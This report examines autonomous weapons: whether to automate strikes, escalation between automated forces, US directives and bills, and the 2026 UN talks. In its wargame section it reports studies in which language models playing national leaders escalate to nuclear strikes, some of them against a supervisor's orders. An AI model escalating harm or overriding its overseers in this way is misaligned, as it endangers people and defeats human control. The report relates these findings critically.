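| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue keeps approval | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
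| Blue automates | 2, −4 | −3, −3 |

Blue does better by automating whatever Red does, and so does Red. Both therefore end up at −3, although both would have scored 0 if they had kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the competitive argument at its strongest. Changing one number at a time shows how much the argument depends on its assumptions:

| Change | Best reply if the enemy keeps approval | Best reply if the enemy automates |
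| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Automate | Automate |
| Being slower costs 2, not 4 | Automate | Keep approval |
| Being faster gains 0.5, not 3 | Keep approval | Automate |
| Mistakes cost 4, not 1 | Keep approval | Keep approval |

When a side gains little by being faster than its opponent but loses a lot by being slower, each side would keep human approval if it trusted the other to do the same. That trust is hard to establish because a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also argues that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

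The game also leaves out partial automation. In the artillery duel, an officer could pre-authorise return fire at any gun in an area without civilians. Suppose that, with this and automatic missile defences, Blue loses only 1.5 from being slower and 0.5 from extra mistakes, and the added risk of escalation is negligible. Blue then scores −2 against an automated enemy, which is better than the −3 it would get from automating everything. The competitive argument therefore holds only if approval is too slow for the particular strikes that still require it.

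### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is already committing money and senior staff to autonomous devices. The Korea Times reports that the Pentagon has 11 combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019. Hegseth's new Autonomous Warfare Command would be the twelfth, led by a four-star officer. *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon wants to triple spending on autonomous warfare and has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them.

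The command still needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent reports that officials plan to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December and to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the memo says, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

This is strong evidence that the Pentagon intends to field many more uncrewed machines, but much weaker evidence that it intends to let them strike without human approval, which the command's mission statement does not mention. Chinese planners who see the budget still can't tell whether the machines will need that approval. If they assume the machines won't, China may automate its own strikes because it expects the United States to do the same.

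### Whether the faster side wins

In a U.S. Department of Defense (2014) simulation of an amphibious war, Chinese forces moved much faster than American and Japanese ones in the first round, so the allies had to attack the islands before they had gathered enough forces. But the report attributed the delay to disagreements between the United States and Japan, which had different aims, and faster weapons would not have settled those disagreements.

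The 2026 war with Iran is a larger test. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, said AI tools helped commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

The United States won by the measure of targets destroyed. But Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed to shipping, mainly with cheap, slow drones, as the analysts Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco argue in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026). A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran* said these drones had no AI "as far as we can tell". Bremer and Grieco think the United States lacked mobile air defences, cheap interceptors and aircraft that could patrol close to the strait for long periods.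 A faster targeting process would not have fixed these equipment shortages.

Preparation helped Iran too. Azizi and van Veen (2026) explain in *America and Israel against Iran* that the June 2025 attack had surprised Tehran, which then dispersed its forces and planned its retaliation in advance. Iran also saved time by letting junior people make firing decisions. An analyst told The National (2026) that Iran was confident in pushing these decisions "to the lowest possible level".

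Azizi and van Veen conclude that by the April ceasefire the attack had neither forced Iran's government to surrender nor brought it down, and that the closure of Hormuz helped bring about the ceasefire. They are harsh critics of the war, but Jim Lamson also told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) on 21 April that it was doubtful whether the United States and Israel had achieved their strategic goals.

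The war is good evidence that fast targeting does not guarantee political success. It can't show what removing human approval would have achieved, because US officers formally approved the strikes. Nobody knows how a slower American campaign would have gone, though it might have left Iran with more missiles to fire at US bases.

In Ukraine, drones cause most casualties. The Korea Times gives an estimate of about 70% of Russian casualties, and the Fox News opinion piece *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought* puts the figure at 96% for March 2026. But people chose the targets for most of these drones, and Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer writing for Georgia Tech (2026), says some of them use AI because of jamming. The casualty figures are therefore weak evidence that faster decisions win.

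Evidence from Ukraine does support a different claim about speed, that an army benefits from improving its weapons quickly. According to the Fox News piece, a Ukrainian non-profit has collected more than 2 million hours of drone footage since 2022, which engineers use to retrain targeting software. An army can retrain software between battles without removing any human approval step.

Speed can also help an enemy that prepares decoys. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons, and the side attacking the decoys reportedly lost about half its force. If half of a force's targets are decoys, it wastes half its missiles, and firing faster uses up its stocks sooner. Talbert still accepts that machines may have to act without people in missile defence or against swarms. In the game's terms, the penalty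 for being slower is high in those cases and may be close to zero for a strike on a building.

### How two sets of rules can start a fight

Automation also creates a risk of escalation that neither side can remove by making its own weapons more accurate. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines accidental escalation as a state unintentionally committing an escalatory act, for example when a fault launches a missile. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other side to see the act as an escalation. Two automated forces could escalate in both ways before their leaders learned that either had happened.

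Suppose that uncrewed patrol boats from Red and Blue meet at night in disputed waters:

| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | A wave pushes Blue's boat towards Red's, which jams it | Jam any boat within 500 metres |
| 5 seconds | Blue's boat sends a drone towards the jammer | Treat close-range jamming as preparation for an attack |
| 20 seconds | Red's boat shoots the drone down | Fire at approaching drones |
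| 25 seconds | Blue's boat fires back and sinks Red's | Return fire when attacked |
| 1 minute | Red's shore battery launches a missile at a crewed Blue warship 60 km away | Retaliate for the loss of a vessel |
| 5 minutes | The missile reaches the warship | |
| 10 minutes | Ministers on both sides receive their first reports | |

Every machine has followed its rules, and each rule looks defensible on its own. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives a similar example, in which border patrol systems accidentally fire on each other and leaders then choose to escalate. In an article that Hvylya summarises, Isaac Flanagan and the retired US general David Petraeus also warn of an exchange "that no human commander intended or authorized".

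Such an exchange grows if each response is larger than the one before. If every response is *k* times as large as the last, the *n*th response to a single shot consists of *kⁿ* shots. With *k* = 1.5, the tenth response is about 58 shots. With *k* = 0.8, the exchange dies out after about five shots in total. Leaders who need ten minutes to intervene face the tenth response if each response takes a minute, but only the first if an officer has to approve each response and takes ten minutes to do so.

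According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation, but people controlled the response in those cases and could hold back. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if an AI had been in control during a false alarm, it could have started a nuclear war. The record of human restraint is therefore weak evidence about how two automated forces would behave.

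### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have already had a runaway exchange between automated systems. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on US shares, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold more whenever trading volume rose, regardless of the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

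US regulators later found that in one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Other buyers withdrew and prices plunged. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes the whole episode as a trillion-dollar crash lasting about 36 minutes.

The exchange's computers then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The futures price stopped falling and soon began to recover, although some shares kept dropping for several more minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

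The crash resembles the patrol-boat example because each program followed its own rules and reacted to other programs' activity. But a battlefield has no neutral authority that can stop both armies for five seconds, as an exchange can stop trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. Armies also hide their positions and intentions from each other, while traders see a common set of prices.

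Physical weapons limit how fast and how long an exchange can run, which makes the comparison with automated trading less alarming. A program can trade thousands of times while a missile flies 60 km, and a ship runs out of missiles long before a trading program runs out of orders. The comparison therefore fits cyberattacks and jamming best, since each response can take well under a second, and long-range missile exchanges least, since each flight gives leaders a few minutes to decide.

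### Wargames with people and with language models

RAND, an American research organisation, tested these dangers in a wargame that it reported in 2020. China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. According to Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China followed an AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

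The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves in the game provide clearer evidence of two other causes. The American players did not understand what China's AI was trying to do, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed machines at little risk. People decided to sink the submarine, so human approval did not prevent the first deaths.

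RAND judged escalation less likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in danger. In its wargame, the allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, but the allies' restraint also let China choose when to escalate. This was only one game, and other players might have acted differently.

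Researchers have since tested language models in the role of national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models and found that all of them escalated to some extent, in rare cases to the point of nuclear strikes. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises both studies.

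*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) covers a larger set of crises, 21 games in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player was told it was an accident.

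| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

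Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, its median peak escalation level was 175 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war, and it lost all four games. With one, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

The games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more restrained. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

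All of these models are out of date, and none was controlling a drone or an interceptor. The results are a reason to be wary of letting a language model recommend retaliation, particularly under a deadline, but they are weak evidence about how the simpler software that fires a ship's gun would behave.

### Brakes that might work

The least burdensome way to limit escalation is to restrict automatic retaliation so that *k* stays below 1. For example, a patrol boat could return fire only at the weapon that fired on it, and stop once that weapon stopped. In the patrol-boat example, requiring an officer's approval before the shore battery fired would have ended the exchange with two machines lost and nobody hurt. An enemy could exploit such a limit by repeatedly destroying cheap drones, so officers would still need to be able to order a stronger response.

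A force can also pause its own attacks automatically. After a set number of shots within ten minutes, its offensive weapons would need human approval again, while its interceptors kept working. *Governing Acceleration*, written by an undergraduate for Oxford Political Review, similarly proposes structured delays for high-risk decisions and human review at escalation thresholds. Unlike the pause in 2010, an automatic pause of this kind stops only one side, which may lose targets while it waits. That risk is easier to justify early in a crisis than in the middle of a war.

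Hotlines are too slow to stop the first few exchanges, but they could prevent later ones. Red's minister could call after ten minutes and explain that the missile launch was automatic. Blue would have good reason to doubt this, since any attacker could say the same. Red would be more convincing if it also ordered its boats home and shut down the battery.

Agreed rules for encounters could prevent the first step. For example, boats could broadcast their identity and keep a kilometre apart. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution judged existing rules for ships and aircraft inadequate for uncrewed ones. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused or cheated. This makes sense because a boat that keeps its distance is less likely to cause an incident whatever the other boat does,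 and it gives up very little speed in a real fight.

Each side can also look for dangerous combinations of rules before deploying its machines. RAND recommended that planners evaluate how new systems and ways of using them could escalate a conflict. A navy could do this by simulating its own rules against several plausible sets of enemy rules. Even without the enemy's actual software, it could discover that its boats treat jamming as an attack, or that its shore battery can respond to the loss of an empty boat by striking a crewed ship.

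## What law and policy require of human control

The law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It does not require a person to approve each shot, but it places duties on the people who plan, order and launch attacks. They must meet those duties whether a soldier or a computer picks the target.

### Three duties in every attack

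Suppose an officer believes that a truck parked beside a market is carrying artillery shells. The rule of distinction allows her to attack only military targets, so she needs good grounds for believing the truck is one. Proportionality forbids the attack if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires her to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose a weapon and a time that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the truck turns out not to be a military target. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its core duties.

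Proportionality is the hardest of the three to automate. The law has no formula for weighing harm to shoppers against the value of destroying the shells, and that value depends on the rest of the battle. If the enemy's guns withdrew an hour ago, the truck matters much less, but a drone's camera can't detect that. The officer can replace the comparison with a simpler rule set in advance, such as no attack if anyone is within 50 metres. That rule is cautious, but it works only if the camera's image is sharp enough to show people.

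Speed mostly affects the duty to take precautions, because the law requires only those that are "feasible". Lawyers generally take this to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer with ten seconds to stop a supersonic missile has no time to telephone an airport, so the law does not require it. But the navy had months to load the flight paths of airliners, set the gun's speed limits and train the crew, so those precautions were feasible.

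It is less clear how far commanders can use the speed of operations as an excuse when their own side chose that speed. Because military considerations count, a commander can argue that a long check would have lost the element of surprise. That argument is reasonable when a launcher is about to drive away, but much weaker when an army buys software that can propose 1,000 targets a day and then employs two people to review them, because the army created the shortage of reviewers itself.

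The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet with a weapon that has no radio link, which is a legal reason to make its approvals expire quickly.

The 1977 protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It sets no threshold for that doubt, and a confidence score can be high even when there is considerable doubt, as the farmland example showed.

### Who answers for a strike nobody approved

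Suppose a munition searching for tanks destroys an ambulance. No person chose the ambulance as a target, and the munition can't be tried. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool.

Investigators then know where to look, but they still have to establish who did something wrong. A war crime generally requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, so an honest mistake is usually not enough. If the commander sent the munition over a town after learning that it often mistook vans for tanks, a prosecutor might have a case. If the testers reported a false-alarm rate they never measured, and the commander relied on it in good faith, the testers are at fault. If ten people each made a small, defensible choice about training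 images, thresholds or the search area, there may be nobody to convict.

State responsibility narrows the accountability gap, because a state answers for unlawful acts by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty. States can also pay without admitting fault, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to compensate the families of passengers killed on Iran Air Flight 655. The people involved made their mistakes without an autonomous weapon, so the difficulty of punishing anyone for a tragic error is not new.

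Autonomy probably makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, because it spreads the decision over more people and more time. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots list the erosion of accountability among their reasons for wanting a treaty. A practical remedy is to have one named officer sign for each activation, including the class of target, the area and the duration, and to have the weapon record what it detected and why it fired. Without the weapon's record, investigators of a strike on an ambulance could not tell whether the cause was a bad order or a bad classification.

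### What the Pentagon's directive requires

In addition to the law, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The "appropriate" level of human judgement is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper in which the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Service also explains that human judgement means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. By this definition, a commander exercises judgement by studying an area, approving enemy tanks as a class, setting a boundary and a time limit, and launching a munition, even if nobody sees the tank it hits.

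For this reason the directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. Yet the official who spoke to NOTUS in June 2026 said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. This is wrong if it means someone must approve each engagement, though it could be right in a much looser sense that counts the person who launches a weapon as in the loop.

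The directive still requires the armed forces to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or prompt an operator for further input. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, information that the officer who readied Patriot's launchers in 2003 needed.

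Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for "urgent military need". The Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and report to Congress every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

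Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against equipment, when attacks are time-critical or too numerous to handle
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

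The second exemption fits the distinction between deadlines and tempo well. A missile heading for a ship is a time-critical attack, but a parked truck that a commander wants to destroy quickly is not. The exemption waives only the senior review, so the weapon must still pass its tests and allow for human judgement. It also covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, though equipment may have people inside, as was the case with both aircraft that Patriot shot down.

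The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to apply too broadly. A munition avoids the senior review if it can attack only the particular armoured column an operator selected, but not if it attacks any armoured vehicle near the road, though the two might run nearly the same software. Pentagon guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, which gives auditors a record to examine, but a programme in a hurry still has an incentive to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous.

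The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright. The Pentagon's 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

It is also policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The department's tenets for responsible AI are weaker still. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of how projects followed them, told NPR in a story carried by KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

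### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that.

No updated directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. By law it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. Until a new text appears, the January 2023 version remains the best guide to Pentagon policy.

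The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Read strictly, that definition would be hard for a munition to meet after it loses its communications link. The published text does not order the Pentagon to drop the human-judgement standard or the senior review, although a classified annex was due within the same 90 days.

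According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum preserves clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. But its accountability clause covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not address who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the timetable within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the letter's argument that an allied country might close its bases or airspace to US forces if a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians there. An enemy could therefore have reason to trick the weapon into killing civilians there.

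Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision and later co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons because unreliable ones are of little use to it. Commanders do have that incentive, but it gives them more reason to reject a drone that misses tanks than one that occasionally hits a tractor, because hitting a tractor does less harm to their own force.

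In a separate memo, Hegseth sped up approval of counter-drone weapons. He ordered on 28 September that their legal reviews finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something material has changed, and they must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations. Faster approval of a counter-drone gun adds little risk if the tests behind it are sound, and it does not change how much time is available in an engagement.

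### Bills in Congress

Congress could give the directive's requirements the force of law, which would stop a defense secretary from removing them unilaterally. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such provisions in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specify features that a weapon must have. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

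The draft would also put the existing review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, so the draft sets conditions for adopting the weapons rather than trying to stop them.

The law's effect would depend largely on how officials read the duty to allow intervention. If an operator must be able to intervene throughout an attack, no weapon could select targets after losing its link, and the law would be far stricter than the directive. If the weapon only needs a stop command that works while the link does, little would change. NOTUS notes that the text does not explain what human judgement would look like in practice.

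Testing is another weak point. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. That could leave the office with too few people to meet a legal duty to test thoroughly.

The Republican majority accepted the committee's language, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The language also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) says Kelly aimed to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed going further on nuclear weapons by also banning AI from targeting them, but the committee left this out.

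None of this was law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, with little time left before Democrats take control of both chambers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support in the bill for the new Autonomous Warfare Command looked tenuous.

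### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the strictest rules, because the directive covers weapon systems and the Senate draft builds on it. CSIS therefore wants to count such software as a weapon system, while Just Security prefers to update the existing definitions without an overhaul.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents in June for managing battles and targeting. Its chief AI officer said the network would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

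Suppose a program scans a city, ranks 200 buildings and sends the top 20 to crews who launch missiles at the coordinates they receive. Each missile is semi-autonomous because a person gave it a target. An official who examines only the missiles will find nothing unusual, although the program chose the buildings and so had more influence over who died than any missile did.

CSIS is right about that gap, but classifying the program as a weapon might change less than supporters of the idea hope. If officers approve each building, the program and missiles together would still count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. The change would matter most for testing, because the Pentagon would have to show that the program works in realistic conditions. A test of Maven could have included out-of-date records like the one for the school in Minab.

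Too broad a definition would also cause problems, because it could cover maps, weather forecasts and fuel databases, which all shape attacks. A workable definition would cover software that nominates individual targets or sends them to weapons, and exclude software that only displays information someone else has interpreted.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban and limit

The ICRC would replace much of this flexibility with fixed rules. As Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, it wants a binding treaty with two bans, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and one on those that directly target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the position it has held since 2021 includes these limits:

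- The targets should be objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- The area, duration and scale of each use should be small enough for a person to judge the particular attack.
- Users should keep the weapons away from places where there are civilians.
- People should be able to supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

A weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its user can't adequately foresee what it will do. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Artillery shells also land where nobody intended, but an officer knows roughly how far they scatter and can draw a circle on a map. Someone using a classifier whose accuracy varies widely from one video to the next has no comparable way to bound its errors. It is hard to decide how much variation is too much, and the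 ICRC proposes no figure.

The restriction to objects that are military by nature covers tanks, which are always military, but rules out bridges, lorries and petrol stations, which become lawful targets only through the way an army uses them. A camera can seldom establish that use. A drone that picked out propane tanks at a petrol station, as Ukrainian experts believe the one in Zaporizhzhia did, would break this rule even if the army had been refuelling there.

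The limits on area, duration and scale address two problems described earlier: civilians may arrive after the last check, and every copy of a program makes the same mistakes.

### The American case and other states' positions

US governments have long argued that existing law governs autonomous weapons, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whatever the technology. On this view, attacks that break those rules are already illegal, and a ban would also stop attacks that comply with them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States does not support a ban, and that officials have said competitors may compel the country to build such weapons.

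The United States also argues, in a 2018 paper quoted by the research service, that automated identification, tracking and engagement can protect civilians by making strikes more accurate and reducing unintended harm. This is plausible for many functions. A missile that tracks a moving vehicle is less likely to hit the house behind it, and a munition could automatically abort its attack if a bus comes into view. But neither function requires the machine to choose the target, so a treaty could restrict target selection and still allow both. The American argument is strongest when a machine would choose targets better than the available people, but published tests have not yet shown that machines do so in cluttered places.

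In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration, rather than a treaty, on the responsible military use of AI. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it may spread good testing practice among allies.

Russia has opposed binding rules more consistently. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The organisation named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that had most notably blocked treaty talks.

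China has expressed support for banning a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five basic features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, runs without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would exclude any weapon with a working off switch and almost any weapon an army would want to buy.

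In 2025, more than 120 states, a majority, supported negotiating a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Many of them share campaigners' standard of meaningful human control, but they do not all agree on what it would require of a particular weapon.

### Geneva in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

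An expert group given three years to draft the elements of an agreement finished on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final text as significantly weaker than earlier drafts but still a good enough basis for negotiating. The text describes the weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

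Some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version leaves out the design and development of weapons, covers only the law of armed conflict rather than all international law, and drops a reference to ethics. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Deleting predictability from the text would leave little basis for the first ban the ICRC proposes, and deleting design would mean the text regulated weapons only when somebody uses them. Narrowing the text to the law of armed conflict leaves out police forces, which work under human rights law. The deletions are also odd from an American point of view, because Directive 3000.09 covers design and development and requires military AI to be traceable and reliable. The United States can change its own directive at any time, which may explain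 why it accepts such requirements there but would not sign an international agreement containing them.

Support for a treaty grew even as the text got shorter. By September, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to support a call to negotiate an instrument. This number was higher partly because more states belong to the UN than to the convention, and a vote at the UN commits them to less.

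The convention's Review Conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as his deadline. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

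The dispute was partly about wording. Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss television. The compromise, reached early on 21 November, gives the expert group two more years. The group may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, but nobody has promised that it will be.

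The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the states agreed for the first time to produce an instrument but kept the right to make it voluntary. Even a binding protocol agreed in 2028 would apply only to states that accepted it, and only after enough of them had done so.

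Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That would avoid the veto and probably produce stronger rules sooner. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind three of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

### Three weapons under five standards

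These standards disagree less about a ship's missile defence than the arguments in Geneva might suggest. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it can be compared with two loitering munitions that have lost their communications links. One munition spends 20 minutes searching an empty stretch of track for tanks, and the other spends six hours searching a town for armed men.

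| Standard | Ship's gun | Tank hunter, 20 minutes | Person hunter, six hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law of armed conflict | Lawful with feasible precautions for other aircraft | Probably lawful if the software is well tested | Almost certainly unlawful with current software |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Not banned as a type, but should fail review |
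| Senate committee's draft | Allowed | Depends on whether a lost link breaks the duty to allow intervention | Should fail for the same reason as under the law |
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed within limits | Doubtful, because nobody can switch it off | Banned |
| Stop Killer Robots | Probably allowed | Depends on what counts as meaningful control | Banned |

All five accept the gun for much the same reasons. Its targets are objects, it fires only at things about to hit the ship, it works in a small area for a short time, and a sailor can switch it off. The sailor can't stop any particular shot against a fast missile, so a treaty that required a usable veto over every shot would ban the gun. Neither the ICRC nor the main campaign asks for such a veto.

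The directive and the ICRC's position differ on the tank hunter. If civilians pass along the track every two hours on average, there is a 15% chance that one arrives within 20 minutes and a 95% chance that one arrives within six hours. The directive lets the commander choose the six-hour period if testing and the law support it, whereas the ICRC wants international rules to restrict that choice. A working link would resolve most of the disagreement, because an operator could cancel the attack. The two standards therefore conflict most on jammed battlefields, where armies most want such a munition.

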